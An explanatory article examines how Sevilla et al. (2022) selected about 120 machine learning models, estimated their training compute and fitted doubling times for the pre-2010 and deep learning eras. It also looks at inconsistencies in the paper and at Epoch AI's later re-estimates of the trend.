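# How Sevilla et al. 2022 dated and measured the deep learning compute era

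## What the paper measured and how it chose its models

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit examples. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of parameters, takes a great deal of it. The amount has grown for as long as people have trained them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much arithmetic went into training about 120 influential models and how fast that amount rose. The earliest model in its history, as InfoQ (2022) noted, is Theseus, a maze-solving robot that Claude Shannon built and that the paper dates to 1952. The latest are from early 2022.

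Sevilla et al. made three main claims. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From about 2010, as deep learning became common, it doubled roughly every six months. In late 2015, companies began to train a separate group of models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others.

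The six authors (Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos) came from six institutions. They posted a preprint in February 2022, revised it in March, and published the paper at that year's International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). The paper predates Epoch AI, the research nonprofit tracking AI trends that people now associate with the work. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a group of volunteers began collecting the data in 2021 and founded the organisation after the paper's success. The *Epoch impact report 2022* dates the founding to April 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founders, including all six of the paper's authors.

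### Training compute and doubling time

Training compute, as the authors count it, is the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware performs in a model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second. A chip has a speed in FLOP/s, and a training run has a total in FLOP.)

The paper counts only the compute used in each model's final training run. Developers often train a model several times to settle choices such as the number of layers. These trial runs also use compute, but papers seldom report them. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary for general readers, says the researchers left the trials out mainly because they could not measure them. The paper's figures therefore understate each project's compute by an unknown amount. If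 the share of compute used for trials changed over the years, total project compute grew at a different rate from the one in the paper.

The trend lines run from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest models of 2022. They span more than 19 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The natural way to describe growth over such a range is by its doubling time, the number of months a quantity takes to double.

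If a typical model takes 10^18 FLOP to train and that amount doubles every six months, a typical model will take 4 × 10^18 FLOP a year later. After five years, the amount will have doubled ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, it would double between 17 and 18 times in five years and grow by a factor of about 200,000. With a doubling time of two years, it would grow by a factor of less than six. An error of a few months in the doubling time can therefore change a five-year projection by a factor of hundreds.

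On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (years)

Here a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) / b, or about 3.6 / b, so a slope of 0.6 OOMs per year means compute doubles every six months.

Researchers usually name algorithms, data and compute as the three inputs to progress in machine learning. Sevilla and his co-authors chose compute because it is the easiest to measure. Datasets are counted in different units, such as images, words or games played, and algorithmic ideas have no unit. They had already studied parameter counts in 2021 and planned to turn to data later. They also treated compute as a rough proxy for progress, since other researchers had found that models tend to improve predictably as training scales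 up. But compute is still an input, and a model can use a great deal of it and achieve little.

### The result they set out to check

The best-known earlier figure came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. They found that compute doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold overall. These numbers are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take a little over five years, roughly the gap between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Other researchers relied on the 3.4-month doubling time, including Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, who used it in early 2022 to project training costs and concluded that growth at that rate could not last.

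OpenAI's 15 systems had to be fairly well known, to have published enough detail for an estimate, and to have "used a lot of compute for their time". The last condition selects systems by the quantity being studied. OpenAI acknowledged this and presented the trend as one in the largest training runs. It separately listed some important results that had needed little compute, which a chart of influential models would have to include. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind later language models. OpenAI estimated its training at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about 10^20 operations. Google's 2016 neural translation system, which was on the chart, took 79 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times as much.

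In 2019 Girish Sastry and others at OpenAI added an addendum on older systems, starting with the perceptron, a simple neural network that they dated to 1959. They found that compute had doubled about every two years up to 2012, in line with Moore's law. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, but only within an order of magnitude for the older ones, because their hardware had varied so much and many papers left out the details.

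By 2021, Alex Lyzhov had added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled. The language model GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. The published doubling times were therefore 3.4 months up to 2018 and more than two years after it, both based on small samples. Sevilla and colleagues aimed to resolve the conflict by using several times as many models.

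### How a model got in

Sevilla et al. selected models in two steps. First, the paper describing a model had to meet three criteria: an explicit learning component, experimental results, and an advance on the state of the art. The learning requirement excludes hand-written programs such as expert systems, which attracted much of the investment in AI in earlier decades. Then the model had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context. They call the models that passed both steps milestone models. If two papers describe the same system, only the more influential one counts.

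These rules leave a lot to judgment. Both steps mention advancing the state of the art, and the second adds the word "important" without defining it. Read strictly, the first step would exclude some of the field's landmarks, since many early neural networks did worse than rival methods when they appeared. The summary is less strict and requires only that a paper aim to advance the state of the art. Sevilla et al. also write that they chose models "mainly" by these criteria, which leaves room for exceptions.

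For models from 2020 onward, Sevilla et al. dropped the formal test and chose subjectively, because a paper needs years to collect 1,000 citations. Of the 93 models they count between AlexNet and February 2022, 62 date from December 2017 or later. A good part of the recent end of the trend, where a few points can change the slope of a fitted line most, therefore depends on their judgment of which models would turn out to matter.

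Sevilla et al. looked for candidate models in literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, the most cited publications of top conferences, and Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and benchmark results. They also took suggestions from individuals and, with permission, used part of the data from three other projects that tracked large models (Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker).

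The paper is inconsistent about how many models it includes. The introduction gives 123. The methods appendix excludes five of these for unusually low compute, which leaves 118, the number on an early version of the main chart. The main charts in the March revision have 121. That revision's chart of exclusions marks seven models, while the text still gives five, and subtracting either number from 123 doesn't give 121. Most likely the authors added models for the revision and redrew the charts without updating all the text. The discrepancy can hardly matter after 2010, where there are many models, but it could matter a little before 2010, where there are only 19.

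To decide which models to exclude, Sevilla et al. compared each model with others published within a year and a half of it and computed a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of its compute and the group's mean. They excluded models more than two standard deviations below the mean, many of which came from new areas of research such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. By default they made no matching cut at the top, because they wanted to study the models that pushed compute upward. Excluding only low-compute models raises the trend line. Because the Hanabi and hide-and-seek papers date from 2019, removing them should also make the line slightly steeper, though with so few exclusions the effect must be small.

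### What the sample leaves out

Sevilla et al. warn that their dataset "is biased in a number of important ways" and probably contains mistakes. Its coverage is thinnest in the early years, with nineteen models from 1952 to 2009, or about one every three years, compared with roughly eight a year from 2010 on.

Sevilla et al. also drew on academic papers in English. They consider the language a minor problem because researchers publish nearly all notable work in English. This seems right for the period, since the dataset includes PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model that Huawei's researchers described in an English paper. The reliance on academic papers is a more serious problem. Companies disclose less about commercial systems, and some papers omit the training time or other facts needed for an estimate. If firms trained very large models in 2020 and 2021 without publishing them, the recent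 end of the trend line is too low and compute grew faster than the line shows. Sevilla et al. list undisclosed models among the possible reasons why growth in compute for the largest systems seemed to slow.

Bias in the sample changes the estimated doubling time only if it changes the slope of the trend line. If the search missed the same proportion of low-compute, little-cited papers in every era, the whole line would be too high but its slope would be right. Sevilla and colleagues expect the gaps to be uneven, because low-compute papers from recent decades are easier to find than those from the 1960s. A wider search would therefore add low points mostly near the later end of the pre-2010 line, which would flatten it and make that era's doubling time slightly longer. For recent years, they expect a wider search to give a shorter doubling time, because the largest models seemed to grow more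 slowly than the others. Including more small experiments would lower the line and make it steeper.

Sevilla et al.'s last argument of this kind is less convincing. They write that notable models tend to be large and recent, and that including a higher proportion of them makes the estimated doubling times longer. But other things being equal, adding large models at the recent end should raise that end of the fitted line and make the doubling time shorter. Their conclusion follows only if the slower growth among the largest models outweighs this effect. The two effects seem to cancel out in their data, since the fit for 2010 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months with or without the largest models. This is reassuring about the models they included, but it cannot rule out a bias in the trend from models they didn't find.

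### The database since 2022

The spreadsheet behind the paper grew into Epoch AI's public database of AI models, which held 3,545 models by 13 June 2026, according to *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation. Only 215 of the models date from before 2010, against 3,306 after. Those 215 are eleven times as many early models as the paper had, though not all of them have a compute estimate. Epoch's staff took them from textbooks and reviews instead of searching systematically, so the larger sample is still biased toward models that later authors chose to mention.

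The inclusion rules have also changed. Under the *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier version of Epoch AI's documentation, a model had to be notable to qualify. Now it needs only reliable documentation, a learning component and an actual training run, and notability is a label given to some entries. A paper is no longer required, so SNARC, Marvin Minsky's early neural learning machine, qualifies without one. A purely theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify, because nobody trained a model for it.

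Epoch AI's documentation sets the citation threshold for the label at more than 5,000, while its main data page still lists the 2022 figure of 1,000. A model can also qualify through more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, historical significance, or the discretion of Epoch's staff.

The newer cost criterion is the one most likely to affect a trend line. A model now counts as notable if its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Sevilla et al. had no such rule in 2022. The cost rule selects models because they used a lot of compute, much as OpenAI did in 2018, and it can admit hardly any from the early decades, when almost nobody spent that much on a training run. A refit of the 2022 trend to today's notable models therefore uses a sample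 that leans further toward expensive recent systems than the original did.

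## How the training compute of each model was estimated

If a paper stated its model's training compute, Sevilla and colleagues used that figure. For the rest, they used two methods from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. One counts the operations, using the model's design and the amount of training data. The other estimates the number of operations from the chips used and how long they ran. Sevilla, Heim and their four co-authors explain both methods in their January 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. They prefer counting, because it is hard to know how close the chips came to full speed, and they advise using both methods where possible as a check.

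### Counting the operations

To process one example, a neural network takes it through the layers from first to last. At each layer the program multiplies the incoming numbers by the layer's parameters and adds up the products. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. The formula for the whole run is:

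training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

An epoch is one run through the training data. The 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. At each layer, the backward pass makes two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The backward pass uses the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass.

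The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward operations is approximate. The first layer has no layer before it, so it needs only one of the two backward calculations. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but the amount is significant only if the program updates them after every few examples. Epoch AI puts the ratio between 1:1 and 3:1, and near 2:1 for deep networks that learn from large batches of examples. The multiplier is therefore normally between 2 and 4. Within that range, using 3 overstates compute by at most half or understates it by at most a quarter.

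Almost all of the arithmetic in training is multiplying a number by a parameter and adding the product to a running total. Chips can do both steps in one instruction, called a multiply-add, and some counting programs treat it as one operation. Sevilla and colleagues count it as two because Nvidia appears to do so when stating its chips' peak speeds. If the two estimation methods used different conventions, their results would differ by a factor of two even with perfect data.

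If a network uses each parameter once per example, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so the formula shortens to 6 × parameters × examples × epochs. Meta's language model Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and trained once on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The short formula does not work for convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, because they apply the same parameters at many places in an image.

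The guide also contains a mistake in its formula for convolutional layers, which counts operations as if each output depended on the whole image rather than a small window of it. In the worked example, which has 400 × 400 images and 5 × 5 windows, this overstates the layer's operations by a factor of 6,400. Epoch AI's web version of *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* has the right formula in its table of layers but uses the wrong one in the example. The mistake probably affected few of the 2022 estimates, if any, because free software reliably counts the operations in a forward pass, and an error of that size would have put a model far above the others on the chart.

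### Inferring compute from chips and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

The utilization rate is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and, in large clusters, from each other.

OpenAI worked out AlexNet both ways. The network trained for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, and a forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. Counting gives:

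1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With 5.5 days (of 86,400 seconds each) and an assumed utilization rate of 33%, the hardware method gives:

5.5 × 86,400 × 2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The two estimates differ by about 2%. OpenAI also published both calculations for four other systems: Seq2Seq (translation), VGG (image classification), DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) and Neural Architecture Search, a Google program that designs networks by training thousands of candidates. The table shows the results of multiplying out OpenAI's inputs, and its last column gives the utilization rate at which the two methods would agree exactly.

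| Model | Counting (FLOP) | Hardware (FLOP) | Larger ÷ smaller | Utilization assumed | Utilization at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.9 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.02 | 33% | 32% |
| Seq2Seq | 1.1 × 10^19 | 8.0 × 10^18 | 1.40 | 33% | 46% |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^18 | 1.02 | 33% | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 1.23 | 50% | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 1.40 | 33% | 24% |

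Some of OpenAI's printed totals don't match its own inputs. The largest gap is for Seq2Seq, where the printed total from counting operations is 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP, but the inputs give 1.1 × 10^19. With either set of totals, the two methods' estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

Sevilla and colleagues made the same comparison for a few models and found differences of at most a factor of 1.7, so they expect most of the estimates in the dataset to be accurate "within a factor of about two". The two methods can also agree for later models. For Llama 2-70B, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's *Records*, 8% below the count.

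The agreement is good evidence that both formulas work when the inputs are known. But only a well-documented model can have two estimates, so the comparison provides little evidence about models whose papers leave out the chip or the training time. The estimates for those models are the most likely to be wrong.

### Filling in missing details

Papers often omitted the hardware or the training time. In their summary for general readers, Sevilla and colleagues write that if a paper didn't name the chip and its authors couldn't either, they guessed it from the year of publication. The guide has a table of average peak speeds for this, compiled from the hardware in 35 papers. With only three or four papers for each year from 2012 to 2021, the averages are erratic. The average for 32-bit arithmetic dips between 2016 and 2017, then jumps about sevenfold between 2018 and 2019. Two identical training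 runs on unnamed chips would therefore get estimates that differ by a factor of about seven if one was published in December 2018 and the other a month later.

The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and many papers omit the format. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 32 bits for work before 2019, when 16-bit training was rare, and 16 bits for large models from companies, which have engineers to optimise their training runs. In their table, the average peak speed at 16 bits is twelve times that at 32 bits for 2018, and seven times for 2020. A wrong guess about the format can cause an error much larger than a factor of two.

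Hobbhahn, one of the paper's authors, measured the utilization rate for 13 image classifiers on a single Nvidia P100 chip and got between 30% and 75% for most of them. Two designs came out at about 4% or less, probably because the profiler, the software that logged the operations, miscounted. It also counted one operation in another network 16 times. For large training runs, the guide cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's language model LaMDA. Sevilla and colleagues recommend 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but say they are "uncertain about what utilization rate is best".

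In the summary, published a month later, Sevilla and colleagues instead write that they often assumed 10%. They don't explain the difference. They may have entered many estimates before they settled on the higher rates, or kept 10% for small projects. The guide does mention 10%, as one forecaster's guess for developers who don't try hard to optimise.

In the guide's example, Sevilla and colleagues estimate the training compute of a version of Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates images. OpenAI reported that it took roughly 2,500 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. They assume 16-bit arithmetic, a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 10% utilization, the estimate would be 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. If compute doubles every six months, that threefold difference equals more than nine months of growth.

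A rate of 10% looks too low for well-run projects, though it may be about right for a graduate student's experiment. For the five systems in the table, the two methods agree only at rates between 24% and 61%, so assuming 10% would have put the hardware estimates 2.4 to 6 times below the counts. Like gaps in the sample, a wrong rate changes the doubling time only if it affects older and newer models unequally.

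Readers can check individual estimates, because Sevilla and colleagues attached their reasoning for each one to its cell in the public spreadsheet. They report that few people had suggested corrections, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it is unclear how many people had looked.

### Counting only the final run

Sevilla and colleagues count only the compute used in each model's final training run. If that run has two stages, they include both pre-training, the long first stage on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts the model to a task.

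The total for Neural Architecture Search covers 12,800 networks, nearly all of them discarded candidates, because the search was the method the paper presented. Epoch AI lists the total at 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is consistent with counting the whole search. But the rule against counting trial runs would exclude all but the last network if a team tried as many designs by hand.

Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much the rule leaves out for three developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, they compared the cost of final runs with each developer's total spending on compute for research and development. The final runs of released models made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models,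 and other research.

These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations was probably higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, the total compute for a recent project could easily be several times that of its final run. The shares may have been quite different in 2012 or 2018, which makes it hard to correct the 2022 dataset for the difference between total and final-run compute.

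### Epoch AI's current practice

The method has changed little since 2022. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, ranks reported figures first and counting operations above hardware estimates. It still lists the wrong formula for convolutional layers. For large training runs, it now gives a typical utilization rate of 30–50%. Missing information remains the main difficulty. Of the 3,731 models that Epoch AI counts in the database, 1,429 have a figure for training compute, and only 63 have a utilization rate that measures the arithmetic that went into training.

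The biggest change is in how Epoch AI describes the uncertainty. Each entry has one of three main confidence labels, which Epoch AI redefined as 90% intervals in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. An estimate stays "Confident" if only the utilization rate is missing. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is less certain because its developers reported training for one week on one V100 chip but didn't report the number format, which could change the result fourfold. Epoch AI treats this as an ambiguity that can make an estimate only "Likely". The estimate for GPT-4 is "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

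Even the narrowest of these ranges is wider than the factor of two from 2022. The two are not quite comparable, because the 2022 claim was about "most" estimates, while a 90% interval has to cover nearly all of them. Each label also describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. But by the current standard, a 2022 estimate with a guessed chip or number format would probably be "Likely" at best. Sevilla and colleagues nevertheless fitted their trends assuming the same error, a factor of two either way, for every model, including those from the 1950s and 1960s. For models before 2012, OpenAI had aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

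If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its researchers fit a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then use the curve to estimate the compute behind the undisclosed model's score. They combine these estimates with whatever they know about the developer's hardware. For the leading language models of 2024, they fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3. The results still depend on which models they choose, because a developer with better algorithms or data can reach the same score with less compute, making the estimate too high.

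## How the 2010 start date and the six-month doubling were obtained

Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's estimated training compute against its publication date and fitted a straight line to each period. The standard method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. On a logarithmic scale, a model at ten times the line's value raises the line as much as a model at a tenth of that value lowers it. The line therefore shows the compute of a typical model, whereas a few very large models would dominate an ordinary average.

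The fitted doubling time for 2010 to 2022 is 5.6 months. The doubling time in months is 3.61 divided by the slope in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, so the slope is about 0.645 OOMs per year, or growth of 10^0.645 = 4.4 times a year. The paper prints slopes to one decimal place, which is too coarse to recover the doubling time, because a printed slope of 0.6 could correspond to anywhere from 5.6 to 6.6 months.

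At 5.6 months per doubling, compute grows about 55-million-fold in 12 years. In their summary for general readers, Sevilla and colleagues write that compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, which would require a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The larger figure does not describe the growth of a typical model. They probably got it by comparing a small model from 2010 with the largest of 2022, which do differ by a factor of billions.

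Individual models lie far from the line. In the fit from AlexNet to February 2022, publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute (R² of 0.60). In an extreme case from December 2014, Epoch AI lists a language model called SNM-skip at 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP and a small image classifier, published less than three weeks later, at 6.2 × 10^14 FLOP, a nearly 500,000-fold difference.

### The 95% interval

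Sevilla and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the slope with a bootstrap. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 98 models at random with replacement from the 98 published since 2010, so some models appeared several times and others not at all. They then multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 and fitted a new line. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 5.0 to 6.2 months, or growth of 5.3 to 3.8 times a year.

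The random factor represents errors in the compute estimates, but it can hardly widen the interval. Models of the same age often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so an extra factor of two adds little scatter. The original scatter also includes any random errors already in the estimates.

The doubling time is less certain than the interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months suggests, because the interval covers only chance variation in which models ended up in the sample. It cannot reflect biased selection, because every resample comes from the same list. It also takes the starting year as given and assumes steady exponential growth, so it would look much the same if growth had sped up or slowed down somewhat. The bootstrap treats the models as independent, although some, such as successive versions of AlphaGo, came from the same team.

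### The case for 2010

Sevilla and colleagues argued for a start date based on when researchers had taken up deep learning. They could have estimated the date statistically instead, by fitting a pair of lines for each candidate year and comparing how closely each pair matched the data.

The usual answer is September 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in image classification. AlexNet was large, it trained on GPUs (graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel), and it clearly beat traditional methods. Sevilla and colleagues reply that earlier models had some or all of these features:

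- **GPU training.** Researchers had spelled out the value of GPUs for large models by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. In 2009, Raina and colleagues used them for a network with 100 million parameters.
- **Depth.** In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers. AlexNet had eight.
- **Records.** Cireşan's networks substantially improved on the best results for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 2010 and 2011. Mikolov's 2010 language model beat all its rivals on a benchmark based on the *Wall Street Journal*.
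- **Speech recognition.** At a 2009 workshop, Deng, Yu and Hinton argued that the field would need deep networks. By early 2012, before AlexNet's win, this had become the dominant view, and the four leading laboratories set it out in a joint paper that year.

These examples show that AlexNet had important predecessors, but they don't establish 2010 as the start date. GPU training began several years earlier, and speech recognition researchers could have changed their minds at any time from 2009 to early 2012. Sevilla and colleagues say that the date is open to "reasonable debate" and that 2010 probably fits the evidence best. In the summary, they put the start "somewhere between 2010 and 2012".

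Sevilla et al. also acknowledge that compute did not jump at the transition. The trend line for the earlier models reaches about 2 × 10^14 FLOP at the end of 2009, and a line for the first years of deep learning starts at about 7 × 10^14. This three- to fourfold gap is small compared with the scatter among models. The growth rate did change, but the change is hard to date because the two lines stay close together for the first year or two.

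Sevilla and colleagues fitted the trend with both starting years and report that their results do not change. The last column of this table shows their doubling times as annual growth.

| Models published | Number of models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Before 2012 | 26 | 19.6 months | 1.5 times |
| From 2010 | 98 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
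| From 2012 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The choice of year moves only seven models across the break. They make up 7% of the later sample, and most of the other models in it date from after 2017, so the later slope barely changes. The 95% interval widens slightly, to 4.9–6.7 months. The same seven models make up more than a quarter of the earlier sample, but that trend line spans six decades, so changing its last two years doesn't affect its slope much.

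Both start dates give almost the same slope, so a two-year error in the start date would barely change the doubling time. For the same reason, the doubling time cannot help identify the start date.

The compute used in 2010 and 2011 is more informative. Epoch AI now lists ten notable models from those two years. The table below compares their typical compute (the geometric mean for each year) with two extrapolations: the slow pre-2010 trend extended forwards, and the fast trend from AlexNet onward extended backwards.

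| Year | Typical compute (FLOP) | Slow line continued | Fast line continued back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 2011 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^16 |

In both years, typical compute was close to the fast line and well above the slow one. This is only weak evidence for a start before 2012, because nine of the ten models are image models and four of the five from 2011 come from one Swiss laboratory, IDSIA, where Cireşan worked.

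The evidence that growth sped up at all is much better. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted lines to only the models that used more compute than any earlier model. For ten such models up to 2009, the doubling time is 19.9 months, with an interval of 14.4 to 30.4. For seven from 2009 to 2016, it is 7.2 months, with an interval of 3.1 to 11.9. The intervals don't overlap, even with so few models.

When Epoch AI's researchers returned to the trend in 2024, they noted that smoothly accelerating growth in training compute could explain the contrast between the decades before and after 2010. In that case, 2010 would be a convenient place to divide the data rather than the year of a real break. They left the question for later work.

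### Two intervals for one trend

Sevilla and colleagues published two doubling times, with different intervals, for what looks like the same trend. The detailed results give 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The summary table near the front of the paper gives 5.7 months for "2010 to 2022", with an interval of 4.3 to 9.0.

The row's label in the summary table is probably wrong, because its compute range fits a period from 2010 to about 2015. The range runs from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which takes about five and a half years at 5.7 months per doubling. From the same starting point, the trend would have reached about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by February 2022, some 16,000 times the printed end value.

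A separate row for 2010 to 2016 supports this reading. It uses 20 models and gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with an interval of 3.9 to 8.5, nearly as wide as the 4.3 to 9.0 in the summary table. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the mislabelling remains an inference, but 98 models spread over 12 years could hardly produce such a wide interval by the same method.

If the inference is right, the interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months is for the whole period, and the early years alone support only a much looser estimate. Over five years, compute would grow about 100 times with a doubling time of 9.0 months and about 16,000 times with one of 4.3 months. The claim that compute was already doubling every six months in the first half of the 2010s rests largely on the assumption that one line fits the whole period.

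Splitting the period at a different date shows how unstable the shorter fits are. From AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months that OpenAI had found. From then to February 2022, it doubled every 4.5 months. But a single line fitted to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either period alone.

This is possible because the two shorter lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, about 20 times lower. Typical compute is unlikely to have fallen that much so suddenly. A cluster of very large game-playing systems in 2016 and 2017 pulled up the end of the first line, though the same pattern appears more weakly when Sevilla and colleagues leave out the largest models. When a line covers only four or five years, a few unusual models near one end can change its doubling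 time by a month or two.

### An error that grows over time

The length of the period also determines how much a drifting error in the compute estimates matters. Suppose the estimates were right at the start of a period but had gradually risen to three times the true values by the end, an error within the margin Epoch AI now allows for even its most certain estimates. Because log₂(3) is about 1.6, the fitted line would include about 1.6 doublings that never happened.

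Over 12 years, a measured doubling time of 5.6 months means 25.7 doublings. If the estimates had drifted up to three times the true values, 1.6 of those doublings would be due to the drift. Removing them leaves 24.1, so the true doubling time would be 144 / 24.1, or about 6.0 months. Over five and a half years, the same rate means 11.8 doublings. Removing 1.6 leaves 10.2, so the true doubling time would be about 6.5 months. If the estimates had instead drifted down to a third of the true values, the true doubling time would be about 5.3 months over 12 years and 4.9 months over five and a half.

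Such a drift could come from the assumed utilization rate. If Sevilla and colleagues assumed 10% for many recent models that achieved 30%, but had better information on the older ones, their estimates of recent compute would be a third of the true values. The bootstrap would not capture this error, because its random factors are independent of each other and of the date, so they mostly cancel out. Even a threefold drift over the full 12 years would leave the doubling time at five to six months.

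### Vision, language and games

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted separate lines for different kinds of model, because image classifiers and language models use different designs and their training compute might have grown at different rates.

| Domain, 2009–2022 | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
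| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

"Other" combines domains with fewer than ten models each, such as speech, robotics and recommender systems. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that vision and language follow the same pattern as the full dataset. The intervals overlap, so the two domains may share a growth rate, but the central estimates imply growth of 4.0 times a year for vision and 5.7 times for language. That difference would compound to a factor of more than 30 over a decade.

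Later data suggest that the gap was real. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4 to 12.2. At that rate, it doubled in less than four months. Epoch AI's researchers think this compute grew so fast because language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields.

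Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend for games. In some of the resamples the fitted line sloped downwards, which gives a negative doubling time. When the slope is close to zero, dividing 3.61 by it gives a huge positive or negative number, so the interval for games shows little except that 13 models were too few. Different games may also be too unlike each other to share a trend, and the sample mixes large corporate projects with small academic ones.

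The six-month figure is an average over fields that grew at different speeds. It also depends on the mix of fields in the sample, which can change from year to year.

### Re-estimates since 2022

By May 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models published since 2010, more than three times as many as the 2022 paper had. It found that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. At that rate, compute doubles about every 5.9 months, which is well within the original interval. Part of this agreement is expected, because the new sample includes most of the old one.

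Models released after the paper would provide a more independent test, but Epoch's estimate for them is too imprecise. Epoch estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 3 to 21 months.

Epoch's researchers also tested whether the trend was a straight line, an assumption used to calculate the 2022 interval. They compared the straight line with three alternatives: a line with a kink, where the growth rate changes once; a line with a break, where the level can jump as well; and a hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps accelerating. More flexible curves always fit a little better, so they scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores.

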